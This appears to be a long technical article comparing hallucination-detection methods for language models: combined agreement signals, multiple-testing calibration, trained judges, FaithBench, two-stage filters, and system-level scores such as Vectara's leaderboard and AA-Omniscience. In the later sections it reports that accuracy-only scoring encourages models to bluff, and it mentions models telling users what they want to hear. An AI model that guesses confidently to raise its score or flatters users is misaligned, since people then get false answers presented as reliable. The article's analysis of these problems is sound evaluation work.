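Suppose a user asks when the Sydney Opera House opened, and the model answers "1973". Five extra samples give "1973" three times, "1974" once and "1966" once. Grouping all six answers, including the original, gives clusters of four, one and one.

Three of the five samples match the original answer, so the match rate is 0.60. The six answers form clusters with shares of 4/6, 1/6 and 1/6, which gives an entropy of 0.868. The maximum for six answers is log 6 = 1.792, so the negentropy is 1 − 0.868/1.792, or about 0.52. If the NLI classifier assigns a contradiction probability of 0 to each matching sample and 0.75 to each of the other two, non-contradiction is (1 + 1 + 1 + 0.25 + 0.25)/5 = 0.70. The model grades its own answer as correct, which counts as 1.0.

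| Signal | Value | Weight A | Contribution | Weight B | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match rate | 0.60 | 0.2 | 0.12 | 0.1 | 0.06 |
| Negentropy | 0.52 | 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.15 |
| Non-contradiction | 0.70 | 0.3 | 0.21 | 0.3 | 0.21 |
| Self-grade | 1.00 | 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.3 | 0.30 |
| **Combined score** | | | **0.68** | | **0.72** |

With a threshold of 0.70, weighting A flags the answer and weighting B passes it. B differs from A only in moving 10% of the total weight from the match rate to the self-grade, and moving 4% would have been enough to change the result. The opening year was 1973, so A raises a false alarm here, but one answer isn't enough evidence to prefer B. If the model tends to grade its own wrong answers as correct, B will also pass more of those. Only a batch of answers whose correctness is known can show whether B prevents more false alarms than it adds missed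 errors.

The weights matter much less when the signals agree. Suppose the model's original answer had been "1966" and four of the five samples had been "1973". The clusters would still have four, one and one members, and the negentropy would still be 0.52. But the match rate would be 0, and non-contradiction would be 0.25 if each of the five samples had a contradiction probability of 0.75. The combined score would be 0.43 under A and 0.53 under B, even with a perfect self-grade.

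BSDetector's formula gives the 1973 answer a consistency between 0.60 and 0.70, whatever the value of α. If α is one half, consistency is 0.65, and the method flags the answer at a threshold of 0.70 only if β is above 0.86. A fixed average that gives the self-grade at least a fifth of the weight would not flag it.

### The 2025 experiments

In the first version of their paper, published in April 2025, Bouchard and Chauhan tested two models that were already old, GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro, on 1,000 questions from each of six public datasets. GSM8K and SVAMP contain arithmetic word problems, CSQA and AI2-ARC are multiple choice, and PopQA and NQ-Open ask for short factual answers. All six include reference answers that a program can compare with the models' responses, so the experiments needed no human graders.

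For each Gemini answer, they computed ten signals: six kinds of agreement between samples, two based on token probabilities, a self-grade and a grade from the other model. They fitted the weights on four fifths of the questions, tested them on the remaining fifth, and repeated this until every fifth had been the test set. They also used the fitting questions to choose the best threshold for each single signal, so the combined score had no unfair advantage from threshold tuning. The table shows the F1 scores for Gemini, with correct answers as the positive class.

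| Question set | Best agreement signal | Best token signal | Best judge | Tuned combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSQA | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| AI2-ARC | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.86 | 0.95 |
| GSM8K | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.34 | 0.62 |
| SVAMP | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.60 | 0.88 |
| NQ-Open | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| PopQA | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.42 | 0.49 |

According to the abstract, the combination typically outperforms its components. In this table, it beats the best single signal by 0.04 on one set, ties it on two, and trails it by up to 0.04 on three. Both average 0.72 across the six sets. On AUROC, the combination ranked first or second on four of the six sets.

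Comparing the tuned combination with the best single signal for each set is harsh on the combination, because the best signal is known only after the test. A user who has to choose in advance may choose badly. The combination came close to the best signal on most sets without that knowledge, which supports using it to avoid a poor choice more than to beat a good one. But the risk of choosing badly was smaller than the choice of ten signals suggests, because the best signal on F1 was always negentropy or non-contradiction, and both rely on the same NLI classifier and the same samples.

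Some of these F1 values also look better than they are. Gemini answered 70% of the SVAMP questions correctly, so a detector that accepted every answer would have an F1 of 0.82. The combination's F1 is 0.88, a gain of 0.06, and the best judge falls well below 0.82. On NQ-Open, where only 28% of the answers were correct, accepting every answer gives an F1 of 0.44, so the combination's 0.57 is a larger gain of 0.13.

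Bouchard and Chauhan report only their own tuned combination, so their experiments can't show how much the tuning contributed. A fixed average such as BSDetector's, or one with equal weights, might have done as well.

Later results more clearly favour combining signals. Bouchard and Chauhan tested four models on the same number of question sets and report that the combination beat the best single signal in 18 of 24 cases on AUROC and 16 of 24 on F1. The cases where it lost or tied all involved short questions with known answers.

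### Turning each signal into a p-value

A weighted average lets a strong warning from one signal disappear among reassuring values from the others. It also gives the user no control over how often the detector flags good answers. Li, Magesh and Veeravalli (2026), in *Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing*, address both problems with a method from statistics. In place of weights, it uses a calibration set of questions that the model is known to answer well. For a new question, the method has three steps:

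1. Compute each signal, turned round so that higher values are more suspicious. Count how many calibration questions have a value at least as high as the new question's. The p-value is (1 + that count) / (1 + the size of the calibration set). A small p-value means that the signal would be unusual for a question the model answers well.
2. Sort the *K* p-values from smallest to largest, and give the *j*-th smallest a cut-off of (*j*/*K*) × *r* / (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*K*), where *r* is the false alarm rate that the user is willing to accept.
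3. Flag the question if any p-value is at or below its cut-off.

This example uses four signals, 999 calibration questions and an accepted false alarm rate of 10%. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 is 2.08, so the cut-offs are multiples of 0.012. On the first signal, 19 calibration questions look at least as suspicious as the new question, compared with 21 on the second, 149 on the third and 399 on the fourth.

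| Order | p-value | Cut-off | At or below? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest | 0.020 | 0.012 | No |
| Second | 0.022 | 0.024 | Yes |
| Third | 0.150 | 0.036 | No |
| Largest | 0.400 | 0.048 | No |

The method flags this question because two signals are fairly unusual together, though neither would trigger a flag alone. A single p-value of 0.012 or less would also have triggered a flag, regardless of the other signals.

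Dividing by 2.08 makes the cut-offs stricter. This correction is needed because the signals all come from the same samples and so depend on one another. When one raises a false alarm, the others often do too. The example leaves out a further safety factor that makes the cut-offs even stricter when the calibration set is small.

Li and colleagues prove that if the calibration set is large enough, the false alarm rate stays below the chosen limit with high probability. The required size depends on the number of signals and on how strict the user wants to be, not on the model or the task. The guarantee assumes that the calibration questions resemble the questions the model answers well in use. If a company calibrates on simple questions and its customers ask harder ones, good answers to the harder questions may vary more in wording and set off more false alarms than the limit allows. Li and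 colleagues tested a calibration set that mixed two datasets and found that AUROC changed by less than 0.3 points. This suggests that the score ranks answers about equally well with mixed calibration data, but AUROC summarizes performance across all thresholds, so it doesn't show whether the false alarm rate at the chosen threshold stayed within the limit.

The experiments also don't directly test the proven guarantee. An earlier version under the same title, by Li, Magesh and Veeravalli (2025), used 1,000 calibration questions, which they acknowledge is too few for a strong guarantee. They adjusted the cut-offs until the false alarm rate was 10%. The results therefore show how many hallucinations the method catches at a 10% false alarm rate, but not whether the formula alone would have achieved that rate.

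### What the method caught

The main experiments in the 2026 version cover four open models, including Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, and three question-answering datasets. Li and colleagues compared their combined method with seven single signals, all based on some form of agreement among 20 sampled answers. At a false alarm rate of 10%, the combined method caught the most hallucinations in all 12 pairings of model and dataset. Its lead over the best single signal ranged from almost nothing to 5.6 percentage points.

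Single signals were much less consistent. Lexical similarity, which measures how many words the samples share in the same order, detected 68% of Mistral-7B's hallucinations on CoQA, a set of questions about short passages, but none on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions. This is the best evidence here that relying on one signal is risky.

Across a wider set of models and datasets, the method's average AUROC was 0.894. The best single signal, which uses a similarity graph to estimate how many separate groups the samples form, reached 0.875. An untuned average of the signals did slightly worse, at 0.872, so the way the signals were combined mattered.

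The choice of signals also mattered. The 2025 version combined only four, and at the same false alarm rate it came first in three of eight pairings, all on TriviaQA. On CoQA it scored below the best single signal for every model, by up to 4.4 points. Even with more signals, a few bad ones can make the result worse. On CoQA with Qwen3-4B, a newer model that writes longer answers, the cluster-based signals did poorly and the combined method did worse than two of its signals.

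These figures depend on an unusual definition of a hallucination. Li and colleagues label questions rather than individual answers. In the standard setting, a question counts as answered well if at least 18 of the model's 20 samples overlap enough with the reference answer, and otherwise it counts as hallucinated. A question with 17 good samples is therefore labeled hallucinated, although a user who asked it would get a good answer 85% of the time.

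This makes the task easier for agreement signals. If 18 or more short answers are right, nearly all of them agree. Questions with mixed answers, where disagreement is easy to see, are all labeled hallucinated. When Li and colleagues relaxed the rule to allow more bad samples, AUROC generally fell, including by more than 8 points for two of the signals on Mistral-7B. They attribute this to a noisier calibration set, but AUROC would also be expected to fall if the strict rule had built agreement into the labels.

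### When the model repeats its mistake

The main objection to this approach is that it misses errors a model makes every time. Suppose a model has learned that Sydney is the capital of Australia, answers "Sydney" in its original response and all five samples, and grades the answer as correct. The match rate, negentropy, non-contradiction and self-grade are all 1.0, and because the weights add up to 1, the combined score is 1.0 under every weighting. Logistic regression doesn't help, since answering "Canberra" six times would produce the same inputs and therefore the same score. The multiple-testing method also fails, because no calibration question can look less suspicious than one with perfect agreement.

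Agreement signals are suited to errors that vary between samples, as when a model hasn't learned a date and gives a different year each time. But Li and colleagues say hallucinations can also come from biased training data and from a tendency to tell users what they want to hear. A model can repeat these errors in every sample.

Such high-certainty hallucinations appear even in the advocates' own results. On NQ-Open, Bouchard and Chauhan kept only the answers whose best agreement score was above 0.6. Accuracy rose from 28% to 63%, but 37% of these high-agreement answers were still wrong. That figure overstates the share of errors that the model repeats every time, because not all of these answers were unanimous. On PopQA, with the threshold chosen for the best F1, 59% of the answers that the combined score accepted were wrong. A stricter threshold would probably have reduced that share but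 rejected more good answers.

The multiple-testing results are consistent with this. At a 10% false alarm rate, the method missed about a quarter of the hallucinated questions on CoQA and 10% to 14% on TriviaQA. On a missed question, no signal was unusual enough, compared with the questions the model answers well, to flag it. Some of the misses may have been good answers that the word-overlap grading marked as wrong, so we can't count them all as confident errors.

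In their later work, Bouchard and Chauhan acknowledge that the NLI-based agreement signals become less effective when the samples vary little. One reason to combine signals is that others can catch errors these miss. A model may repeat a wrong name while giving it a low token probability, and a second model with different training may recognise the error. Tuning on local answers should then give more weight to the signals that catch the errors common there. Bouchard and Chauhan also present the score as a way to decide which answers to block or send to a reviewer. For that purpose, it only has to do better than picking answers at random, and the rise from 28% to 63% shows that it can do much better.

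Whether the other signals can catch errors that the agreement signals miss depends on their weight. If the agreement signals are all 1.0 and an external judge grades the answer 0, the combined score is 1 minus the judge's weight. At a threshold of 0.70, the judge needs a weight above 0.3 to flag the answer, since a weight of 0.2 leaves the score at 0.80. Tuning will give the judge that much weight only if its grades are useful across the whole graded set. A judge that catches rare confident errors but adds noise elsewhere may get almost no weight.

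The multiple-testing rule seems better suited to cases where one signal disagrees with the rest, but a judge with only three grades causes a problem there too. If the judge marks 5% of good answers as incorrect, a grade of 0 has a p-value of about 0.05. That is above even the loosest cut-off in the four-signal example, so the judge could never flag an answer without support from the other signals. Li and colleagues left judges out of their combination, so they didn't test the rule with one.

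The judges in the 2025 experiments were too weak to fill the gap. On SVAMP, the better of the two had an AUROC of 0.51, barely above chance, while negentropy reached 0.88. Bouchard and Chauhan note that newer models or different prompts might produce better judges.

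## Language-model judges that score several criteria

Bouchard and Chauhan's judges could only reply that an answer was correct, incorrect or uncertain, and they performed poorly. Advocates of language-model judges argue that a better prompt makes the same kind of model perform much better. A classifier such as HHEM learns one notion of support from its training pairs and needs new pairs to change it, whereas a judge only needs a new prompt. The same model can check a contract summary and then a physics answer, and its prompt can specify whether a true but unsupported remark counts as an error. Language models are also trained on far more text than small classifiers, which should help them catch subtle errors, such as a summary that merges two architects from the source into one person.

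A judge can work with only the question and the answer, so it can be used when the other evaluators lack the inputs they need. Yang and colleagues give the example of a news agency checking text from an unknown model, with no source text, no token probabilities and no way to sample more answers. The judge can also be small; theirs has 7 billion parameters and takes about 0.23 seconds to grade an answer once.

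### Checking an answer claim by claim

Claim-level judging has three steps:

1. A language model splits the answer into claims and rewrites each one so that it makes sense alone. "She won another in 1911" becomes "Marie Curie won a Nobel Prize in 1911".
2. The judge compares each claim with the source and replies "supported" or "unsupported".
3. A program divides the number of supported claims by the total.

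Suppose the source gives 1911 as the year of Curie's chemistry prize, and the answer reads "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw in 1867 and won Nobel Prizes in physics in 1903 and in chemistry in 1912". A coarse split produces three claims, one for her birth and one for each prize, and the score is 2/3, or 0.67. A finer split separates each event from its date, producing six claims. Only the last is wrong, so the score is 5/6, or 0.83. Because the same answer gets different scores, a threshold chosen with one splitting prompt doesn't suit another.

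Splitting a sentence into separate claims can also hide an error in the connection between two facts. "The minister resigned because of the scandal" might become "The minister resigned" and "There was a scandal". A source that mentions the scandal but attributes his resignation to illness would support both claims.

The amount of computation depends on how the claims are grouped into prompts. With a separate call for every claim, an answer with 32 claims takes 33 calls, and the judge processes the source 32 times. Putting all the claims into one prompt reduces the total to two calls.

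### Criteria, weights and grades

Human-like Criteria Probing, a method by Yang and colleagues, divides the judgment into separate criteria instead of dividing the text. They argue that people judge an answer on several qualities and weigh them differently depending on the subject. Their prompt lists five general criteria, each graded from 1 to 10: factual verification, logical consistency, semantic accuracy, social fairness and timeline verification. Under factual verification, for example, a statistic that is off by less than 5% earns 6 to 8 points, while a wrong person or event earns 3 to 5.

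The judge uses this list to write criteria that suit the question and gives each a weight. It comments on the answer under each criterion and produces an overall grade, which is a weighted average of the grades on the criteria. Bouchard and Chauhan's combined score uses the same formula.

Suppose someone asks a model for the maximum daily dose of paracetamol for a healthy adult. The usual limit is 4 grams, but the model answers "8 grams, in evenly spaced doses".

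| Criterion | Weight | Grade | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual accuracy | 50% | 1 | 0.5 |
| Logical consistency | 20% | 9 | 1.8 |
| Clarity | 30% | 9 | 2.7 |
| **Overall** | | | **5.0** |

A dangerous answer gets a middling grade because it is clear and consistent. With 80% of the weight on factual accuracy, the grade would be 2.6. This is the argument for letting the judge set the weights, since a question about a dose needs different weights from a request to explain a poem. But the judge has to choose them well. When all the other grades are 10, a factual grade of 1 brings the total below 5 only if factual accuracy has more than 56% of the weight.

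A single bad grade lowers a weighted geometric mean more than a weighted arithmetic mean. The geometric mean is the product of the grades, each raised to the power of its weight. With the weights in the table, grades of 1, 9 and 9 give 1^0.5 × 9^0.2 × 9^0.3 = 3.0.

In practice, the judge does the arithmetic itself. The prompt's output format has fields for the criteria and weights, the analysis and the overall score, but not for the grade on each criterion, so a program can't check the sum. This would explain the inconsistent grade in the earlier Winter Olympics example.

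### How the judge learns to grade

Yang and colleagues start from Qwen-2.5-7B, an open model, and train it on questions with reference answers. For each question, the model under test writes nine answers, and the reference answer is the tenth. BLEURT, an older trained model that measures how close two texts are in meaning, compares each generated answer with the reference. The target grade is this similarity multiplied by 10 and rounded down, with a minimum of 1, so a similarity of 0.73 gives a target of 7. The reference answer has a target of 10.

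The judge then grades each answer several times and earns a reward for each attempt:

reward = 1 − |grade − target| / 9

If the target is 7, a grade of 7 gets a reward of 1 and a grade of 4 gets 0.67. Output that doesn't follow the format gets 0. Training makes attempts with above-average rewards more likely. Nobody has to label hallucinations, but someone must have written the reference answers.

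The reward depends only on the overall grade and the format, so an attempt with irrelevant criteria receives the same reward as a well-reasoned one that reaches the same grade. Yang and colleagues describe the criteria and weights as an explanation of the decision, but the training does not ensure that the written analysis determines the grade.

In use, the judge grades each answer five times and the program averages the grades. The table shows AUROC, in percent, averaged over four question-answering datasets, for answers from two models.

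| Method | What it needs besides the question and answer | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model grades its own answer | Access to the model | 58.1 | 55.8 |
| Semantic entropy | Several sampled answers | 73.2 | 74.6 |
| SAPLMA | The model's internal activations | 78.0 | 79.5 |
| Criteria Probing, trained | Nothing | 88.2 | 89.6 |

The judge sees only text, so its ten-point lead over a method that reads the model's internal activations is surprising. Most of the lead seems to come from training. On TriviaQA, with answers from Llama-3.1-8B, self-grading has an AUROC of 56.1. The criteria prompt without training reaches 66.5, and training raises that to 86.3.

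Yang and colleagues credit the first gain of about ten points to the criteria. But the self-grading baseline also uses a different grader model and a different kind of score, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the criteria. A fairer test, which their experiments don't include, would train the same judge with the same reward to give one overall grade without listing any criteria. Their experiments show that the graded target matters. When the reward only distinguished right from wrong, AUROC fell from 86.3 to 79.1 on TriviaQA, and from 90.1 to 51.8, close to chance, on CoQA.

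The labels are a bigger problem, because BLEURT both supplies the target grades in training and decides which test answers count as hallucinated, with 0.5 as the cut-off. This gives a judge trained to predict BLEURT an advantage over methods that weren't. Yang and colleagues repeated the TriviaQA experiment with labels from another language model, DeepSeek-V3, which compared the answers with the references. The trained judge then had an AUROC of 80.4, against 80.0 for SAPLMA, a difference well within the variation between data splits. The AUROC of perplexity, a signal based on token probabilities, fell from 80.6 to 53.8 with the same change of labels. The trained judge is still useful, since it needs only text and matches a method that reads the model's activations, but the evidence for a ten-point lead is weak.

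### Variation from one run to the next

A judge that samples its words at random can score the same answer 4 on one run and 6 on the next. Yang and colleagues measured the effect of this variation by averaging scores over different numbers of runs. The figures are again AUROC in percent for answers from Llama-3.1-8B.

| Dataset | 1 run | 2 runs | 5 runs | 10 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 85.2 | 85.7 | 86.3 | 86.3 |
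| SciQ | 85.1 | 85.5 | 86.0 | 86.1 |
| NQ Open | 86.9 | 89.3 | 90.4 | 90.4 |
| CoQA | 88.6 | 89.4 | 90.1 | 89.9 |
| Seconds per answer | 0.23 | 0.47 | 1.13 | 2.28 |

Averaging five runs instead of using one adds between 1.0 and 3.5 points and takes almost five times as long. Further runs add practically nothing. Part of the gain may come from breaking ties rather than from reducing noise. A single run can produce only ten different grades, so many answers tie, while the average of five runs can take 46 values and separates more of them.

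Yang and colleagues also give a mathematical bound. For *K* runs, the probability that the average grade is at least *u* points away from the judge's long-run average is at most 2e^(−2*Ku*²/81). For five runs and a gap of one point, the bound is 1.77, which is uninformative because a probability can't exceed 1. Lowering it to 5% for the same gap would take 150 runs. The formula allows for the most erratic judge possible on a scale from 1 to 10, so the measurements in the table are a better guide to how many runs to use.

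As with agreement between samples, averaging does nothing about a mistake that the judge makes in every run.

### FaithBench: summaries on which detectors disagree

If judges are better at catching subtle errors, the advantage should show on hard cases. *FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2024) collects such cases from Vectara's hallucination leaderboard, where many models summarise the same passages. The passages come from older datasets for inference, fact-checking and summarisation. Some are deliberately confusing, such as those that combine information about two unrelated people in the same profession.

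The benchmark covers ten models from eight families, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash and two sizes of Llama 3.1. To find hard cases, the team ran five detectors on the summaries: three trained checkers (HHEM-2.1-Open and two from Google), plus GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo as judges. A summary counted as challenging if the detectors disagreed about it. The team kept passages for which at least seven of the ten summaries were challenging, then removed noisy passages and those that required knowledge of European sports. That left 66 passages and 660 summaries.

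Eleven annotators, most of them specialists in hallucination detection, marked suspicious spans and gave each span one of three labels:

- *Questionable* means that reasonable people could disagree about whether the span is a hallucination.
- *Benign* means that the source doesn't support the span, but general knowledge or common sense does and a reader would accept it. Adding that Paris is in France would be an example.
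- *Unwanted* covers the remaining hallucinations, both those that contradict the passage and those that are neither supported nor true.

Each summary takes the worst label among its spans, ranked from worst to best as unwanted, questionable and benign. At least two people labelled each summary, first separately and then after discussion. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (1 is perfect and 0 is chance), was sometimes as low as 0 in the first round. After discussion it reached 0.75 for telling clean summaries from unwanted hallucinations, but only 0.58 when questionable cases formed a separate class. Some of the detectors' errors here are therefore on cases where experts also disagree.

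In the detector test, unwanted and questionable summaries count as hallucinated, and benign ones count as good. The table gives balanced accuracy and macro F1 (the average of the F1 scores for hallucinated and good summaries), both in percent.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy | Macro F1 | Helped select the cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo as judge | 57.7 | 43.6 | No |
| GPT-4o as judge | 56.3 | 40.8 | Yes |
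| HHEM-2.1 | 55.7 | 40.9 | No |
| MiniCheck (DeBERTa version) | 55.0 | 54.9 | No |
| HHEM-2.1-Open | 51.4 | 32.4 | Yes |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo as judge | 44.9 | 37.4 | Yes |

The best judge leads the best classifier by two points, a small gap for a sample of 660 summaries, and the weakest judge does worse than guessing. On macro F1, MiniCheck beats every judge by more than ten points. These results give little support to the view that prompted models handle subtle errors better than classifiers, at least for 2024 models.

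The way the cases were selected pushes these detectors' scores down, so the low figures don't mean that they are near chance on ordinary summaries. Whenever five detectors split three to two, either two or three of them are right, so their average accuracy on those cases must lie between 40% and 60% however good they are. This limit applies directly to the detectors that helped select the cases, and probably in part to others that make similar mistakes. The label scheme also penalizes strict source checkers. Going by the rates Bao and colleagues report for each model, about three in ten of the "good" summaries contain a benign addition, which a checker such as HHEM is supposed to flag.

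About two thirds of the summaries count as hallucinated. Given that share, GPT-4o's scores on the two measures imply that it flags roughly 17% of the hallucinated summaries and passes about 95% of the good ones. HHEM-2.1-Open flags only about 8% of the hallucinated ones. MiniCheck errs in the other direction and flags most summaries of both kinds. GPT-4o is therefore heavily biased towards approval on difficult cases, and averaging more runs wouldn't correct that.

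### Showing the judge labelled examples

*Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (Tamber, Bao and colleagues, 2025) responds to these weaknesses with FaithJudge, which gives the judge human-labelled summaries of the same passage by other models before it grades a new one. If earlier models merged two people from the passage and annotators marked the error, the judge has an example of an error that models make on this passage. The labels also show how strict to be about borderline additions.

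Tamber and colleagues report that the examples substantially improve automated evaluation, and they have built a new leaderboard around the method. The leaderboard covers summaries, question answering and descriptions of structured data. The method suits a leaderboard because the passages stay the same while the models change, so one round of human labelling can serve every future model.

A company that summarises its customers' emails has no labelled summaries of each new email to show the judge. Producing them would mean having several models summarise the email and paying people to mark the errors, which costs far more than having a person read the one summary that matters. The company could show the judge labelled summaries of other emails, but these would only convey how strict to be, not which mistakes the new email is likely to cause. FaithJudge's accuracy on its own passages is therefore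 not an estimate of a judge's accuracy on unseen documents.

### Sending only doubtful answers to the judge

The usual way to contain a judge's cost is to put a cheap filter in front of it. The filter scores every answer, passes those with high scores, blocks those with low scores and sends the rest to the judge. The average cost per answer is:

cost = filter cost + escalated share × judge cost

At the prices in the MiniCheck comparison, checking 1,000 claims costs about $0.02 with MiniCheck and $8.23 with GPT-4. If MiniCheck serves as the filter and escalates 20% of the claims to GPT-4, the total is $0.02 + 0.20 × $8.23 = $1.67, about a fifth of the cost of using GPT-4 alone. With a filter this cheap, nearly all of the cost comes from the escalated claims. A filter that costs half as much as the judge saves money only if it escalates fewer than half of the claims.

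The effect on accuracy depends on which errors reach the judge. The first section's table has 100 answers, 40 of them hallucinated. Suppose the system passes the answers scored 0.9, blocks those scored 0.1 and sends the 40 in between to the judge. Of those 40, 21 are hallucinated and 19 are good. Another 10 hallucinated answers scored 0.9 and go straight to the user, so even with a perfect judge the system catches at most 30 of the 40 hallucinated answers, a recall of 0.75.

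| Arrangement | Judge calls | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter alone, threshold 0.5 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Good judge on every answer | 100 | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Filter, then good judge | 40 | 0.65 | 0.90 |
| Filter, then lenient judge | 40 | 0.31 | 0.87 |

The good judge in this example catches 80% of hallucinated answers and passes 90% of good ones. Adding the filter cuts calls to the judge by 60%. The combination also raises fewer false alarms than the judge alone, because many good answers never reach the judge, but it misses more hallucinations. The lenient judge catches 17% of hallucinated answers and passes 95% of good ones, as GPT-4o seems to on FaithBench. It passes most of the bad answers that the filter alone would have blocked, so recall falls to about half that of the filter alone.

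Two-stage designs rely on the judge being accurate on the cases that are hard for the filter. A judge's average accuracy on all answers doesn't measure this well, and the FaithBench results suggest that a judge can do poorly on such cases. GPT-4o is now more than two years old, though, and newer judges may well do better. Developers can check by having people grade a sample of the escalated answers and comparing the judge's verdicts with the filter's on that sample.

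One variant uses a small classifier to estimate how risky a question is, then chooses the check before any detector runs on the answer. Questions that look safe get a lightweight agreement check, ordinary ones a source checker, and risky ones a search for outside evidence. Average resource use is then each method's resource use weighted by its share of the traffic. The weakness is that wrong answers to safe-looking questions get the least scrutiny.

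## Scores for a whole system: error rates, refusals and user ratings

The evaluators described so far score one answer at a time. Someone choosing between two models, or deciding whether a product is ready for customers, needs to know how a system behaves over thousands of requests. Advocates of system-level scores argue that reliability should be judged across all of those requests, since even a poor model gets some answers right. They also argue that a useful assessment has to combine the error rate with the answer rate, because a model can avoid errors by refusing to answer.

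### Vectara's leaderboard

Vectara has published a ranking of models by hallucination rate since 2023. The leading models eventually had similar scores, so Vectara rebuilt the leaderboard with harder material in November 2025. The new version has 7,731 articles, up from 1,000. They come from ten fields, including law, medicine, finance and sport, and some are as long as 32,000 tokens. About half are simple, such as a news feature on panic attacks, and the rest are complex, such as a technical manual's account of how a device starts up. Vectara keeps the articles private, which makes it harder for developers to train on them.

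Each model goes through the same procedure:

1. The model receives an article and a fixed prompt. The prompt asks for a concise summary that uses only the passage, without inference or outside knowledge, and that is at most a fifth of the passage's length. If the text is unreadable or insufficient, the model should reply with a set sentence saying that it can't summarise it.
2. The commercial version of HHEM scores each summary, and any score below 0.5 counts as a hallucination.
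3. The hallucination rate is the number of hallucinated summaries divided by the number of articles the model summarised.

The leaderboard has four columns: the hallucination rate, the factual consistency rate (100% minus the hallucination rate), the answer rate and the average summary length in words. A longer summary has more chances to include an error, and the prompt sets a maximum length but no minimum, so a model that writes short summaries has an advantage.

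At launch, Google's lightweight Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the lowest hallucination rate, at 3.3%. Gemini 3 Pro, which Google had just released as its most capable model, had a rate of 13.6%. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Grok 4 were all above 10%. Newer models have since overtaken these, but the figures show that the strongest reasoning models of the time did worse than a small, cheap one.

A gap that large can't be due to chance. With 7,731 articles, a measured rate of 3.3% has a margin of error of about 0.4 percentage points, compared with 1.1 points for 1,000 articles. But a larger sample doesn't remove HHEM's mistakes, which may be more common with one model's writing style than with another's.

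### How refusals lower the rate

A hallucination rate that counts only the articles a model summarises falls when the model refuses the hard ones. Suppose two models each receive 800 easy articles and 200 hard ones. Both hallucinate on 2% of the easy articles they summarise and 20% of the hard ones. Model A summarises every article, while model B refuses 150 of the hard ones.

| | Model A | Model B |
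|---|---|---|
| Easy articles summarised | 800 | 800 |
| Hard articles summarised | 200 | 50 |
| Hallucinated summaries | 16 + 40 = 56 | 16 + 10 = 26 |
| **Hallucination rate** | 5.6% | 3.1% |
| **Answer rate** | 100% | 85% |
| Good summaries | 944 | 824 |

B's hallucination rate is little more than half of A's, although the two are equally likely to hallucinate on any article that both summarise. Vectara acknowledges this problem and publishes the answer rate for that reason. Its launch chart of the top 25 models also left out any model with an answer rate below 95%, which limits the distortion. If B could refuse only 50 hard articles, its rate would be 46/950, or 4.8%.

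Refusing can also be a skill. If B could predict which summaries it would get wrong and refused 50 of those, its hallucination rate would be 6/950, or 0.6%, and its users would lose only faulty summaries. The answer rate shows how often a model refuses, but not whether it refuses the requests it would have got wrong.

Choosing between A and B requires a view on how much harm a false summary does. B's refusals cost its users 120 good summaries and spare them 30 bad ones. If a good summary is worth one point, a refusal nothing and a hallucinated summary minus *k* points, the totals are:

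A = 944 − 56*k*

B = 824 − 26*k*

A and B are equal when *k* is 4. A company that summarises news for casual readers might set *k* well below 4 and prefer A, while a law firm might set it well above 4 and prefer B.

### Why accuracy alone rewards guessing

Multiplying the answer rate by the factual consistency rate gives the share of requests that get a factually consistent summary, which is 94.4% for A and 82.4% for B. This product counts refusals and hallucinations equally as failures, so using it as the score is a choice to set *k* to zero.

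Many tests of factual knowledge give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, argue that this scoring encourages models to bluff. A model with a 20% chance of guessing a date correctly would average 0.2 points by guessing and zero by answering "I don't know". Guessing can never lower the score, so developers who select models by accuracy will tend to select models that guess. The paper also derives a lower bound on the rate of confident falsehoods from the errors that arise in a model's initial training.

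A penalty for wrong answers discourages the model from guessing when it is unsure. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses *k* points and a refusal scores 0. If the model is right with probability *p*, a guess earns *p* − *k*(1 − *p*) points on average, which is positive only when *p* is greater than *k*/(1 + *k*). The model should therefore answer when it is more than 50% sure if *k* is 1, and more than 80% sure if *k* is 4.

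OpenAI illustrated the argument with results from two of its models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The last row is an added calculation.

| | o4-mini | gpt-5-thinking-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 24% | 22% |
| Wrong | 75% | 26% |
| Declined | 1% | 52% |
| Correct minus wrong | −51 | −4 |

On accuracy alone, o4-mini scores two points higher, even though it gives almost three times as many wrong answers. At *k* = 1, it scores 47 points lower.

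### An index that penalises wrong answers

Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, built a benchmark around this argument. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) explains that a language-model agent writes factual questions from reliable texts, and people review the questions. The models being tested must answer from memory, so the benchmark measures factual correctness rather than faithfulness, which Vectara's leaderboard measures. Version 1.1 has 3,000 questions on business, health, law, software engineering, the sciences and the humanities.

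The main result is a net score:

net score = 100 × (correct − incorrect) / all questions

The index ranges from −100 to 100. A model that declines every question scores 0, which is higher than the score of any model that is wrong more often than it is right. Jackson and colleagues say the index reflects how useful a model would be in practice. That depends on the user, because the formula fixes *k* at 1, which gives right and wrong answers equal weight. A wrong answer about a drug interaction does more harm than a right one does good, while a wrong suggestion in a pub quiz may do no harm.

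Artificial Analysis also reports a hallucination rate, but it defines this differently from Vectara:

hallucination rate = incorrect / (incorrect + partial + not attempted)

The denominator includes only the questions the model didn't get right, so the rate measures how often the model gave a wrong answer when it should have admitted it didn't know. Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 questions right and 10 wrong, and declines 30. Its hallucination rate is 10/40, or 25%. Dividing by the questions it answered, as Vectara does with articles, gives 10/70, or 14%. Dividing by all the questions gives 10%.

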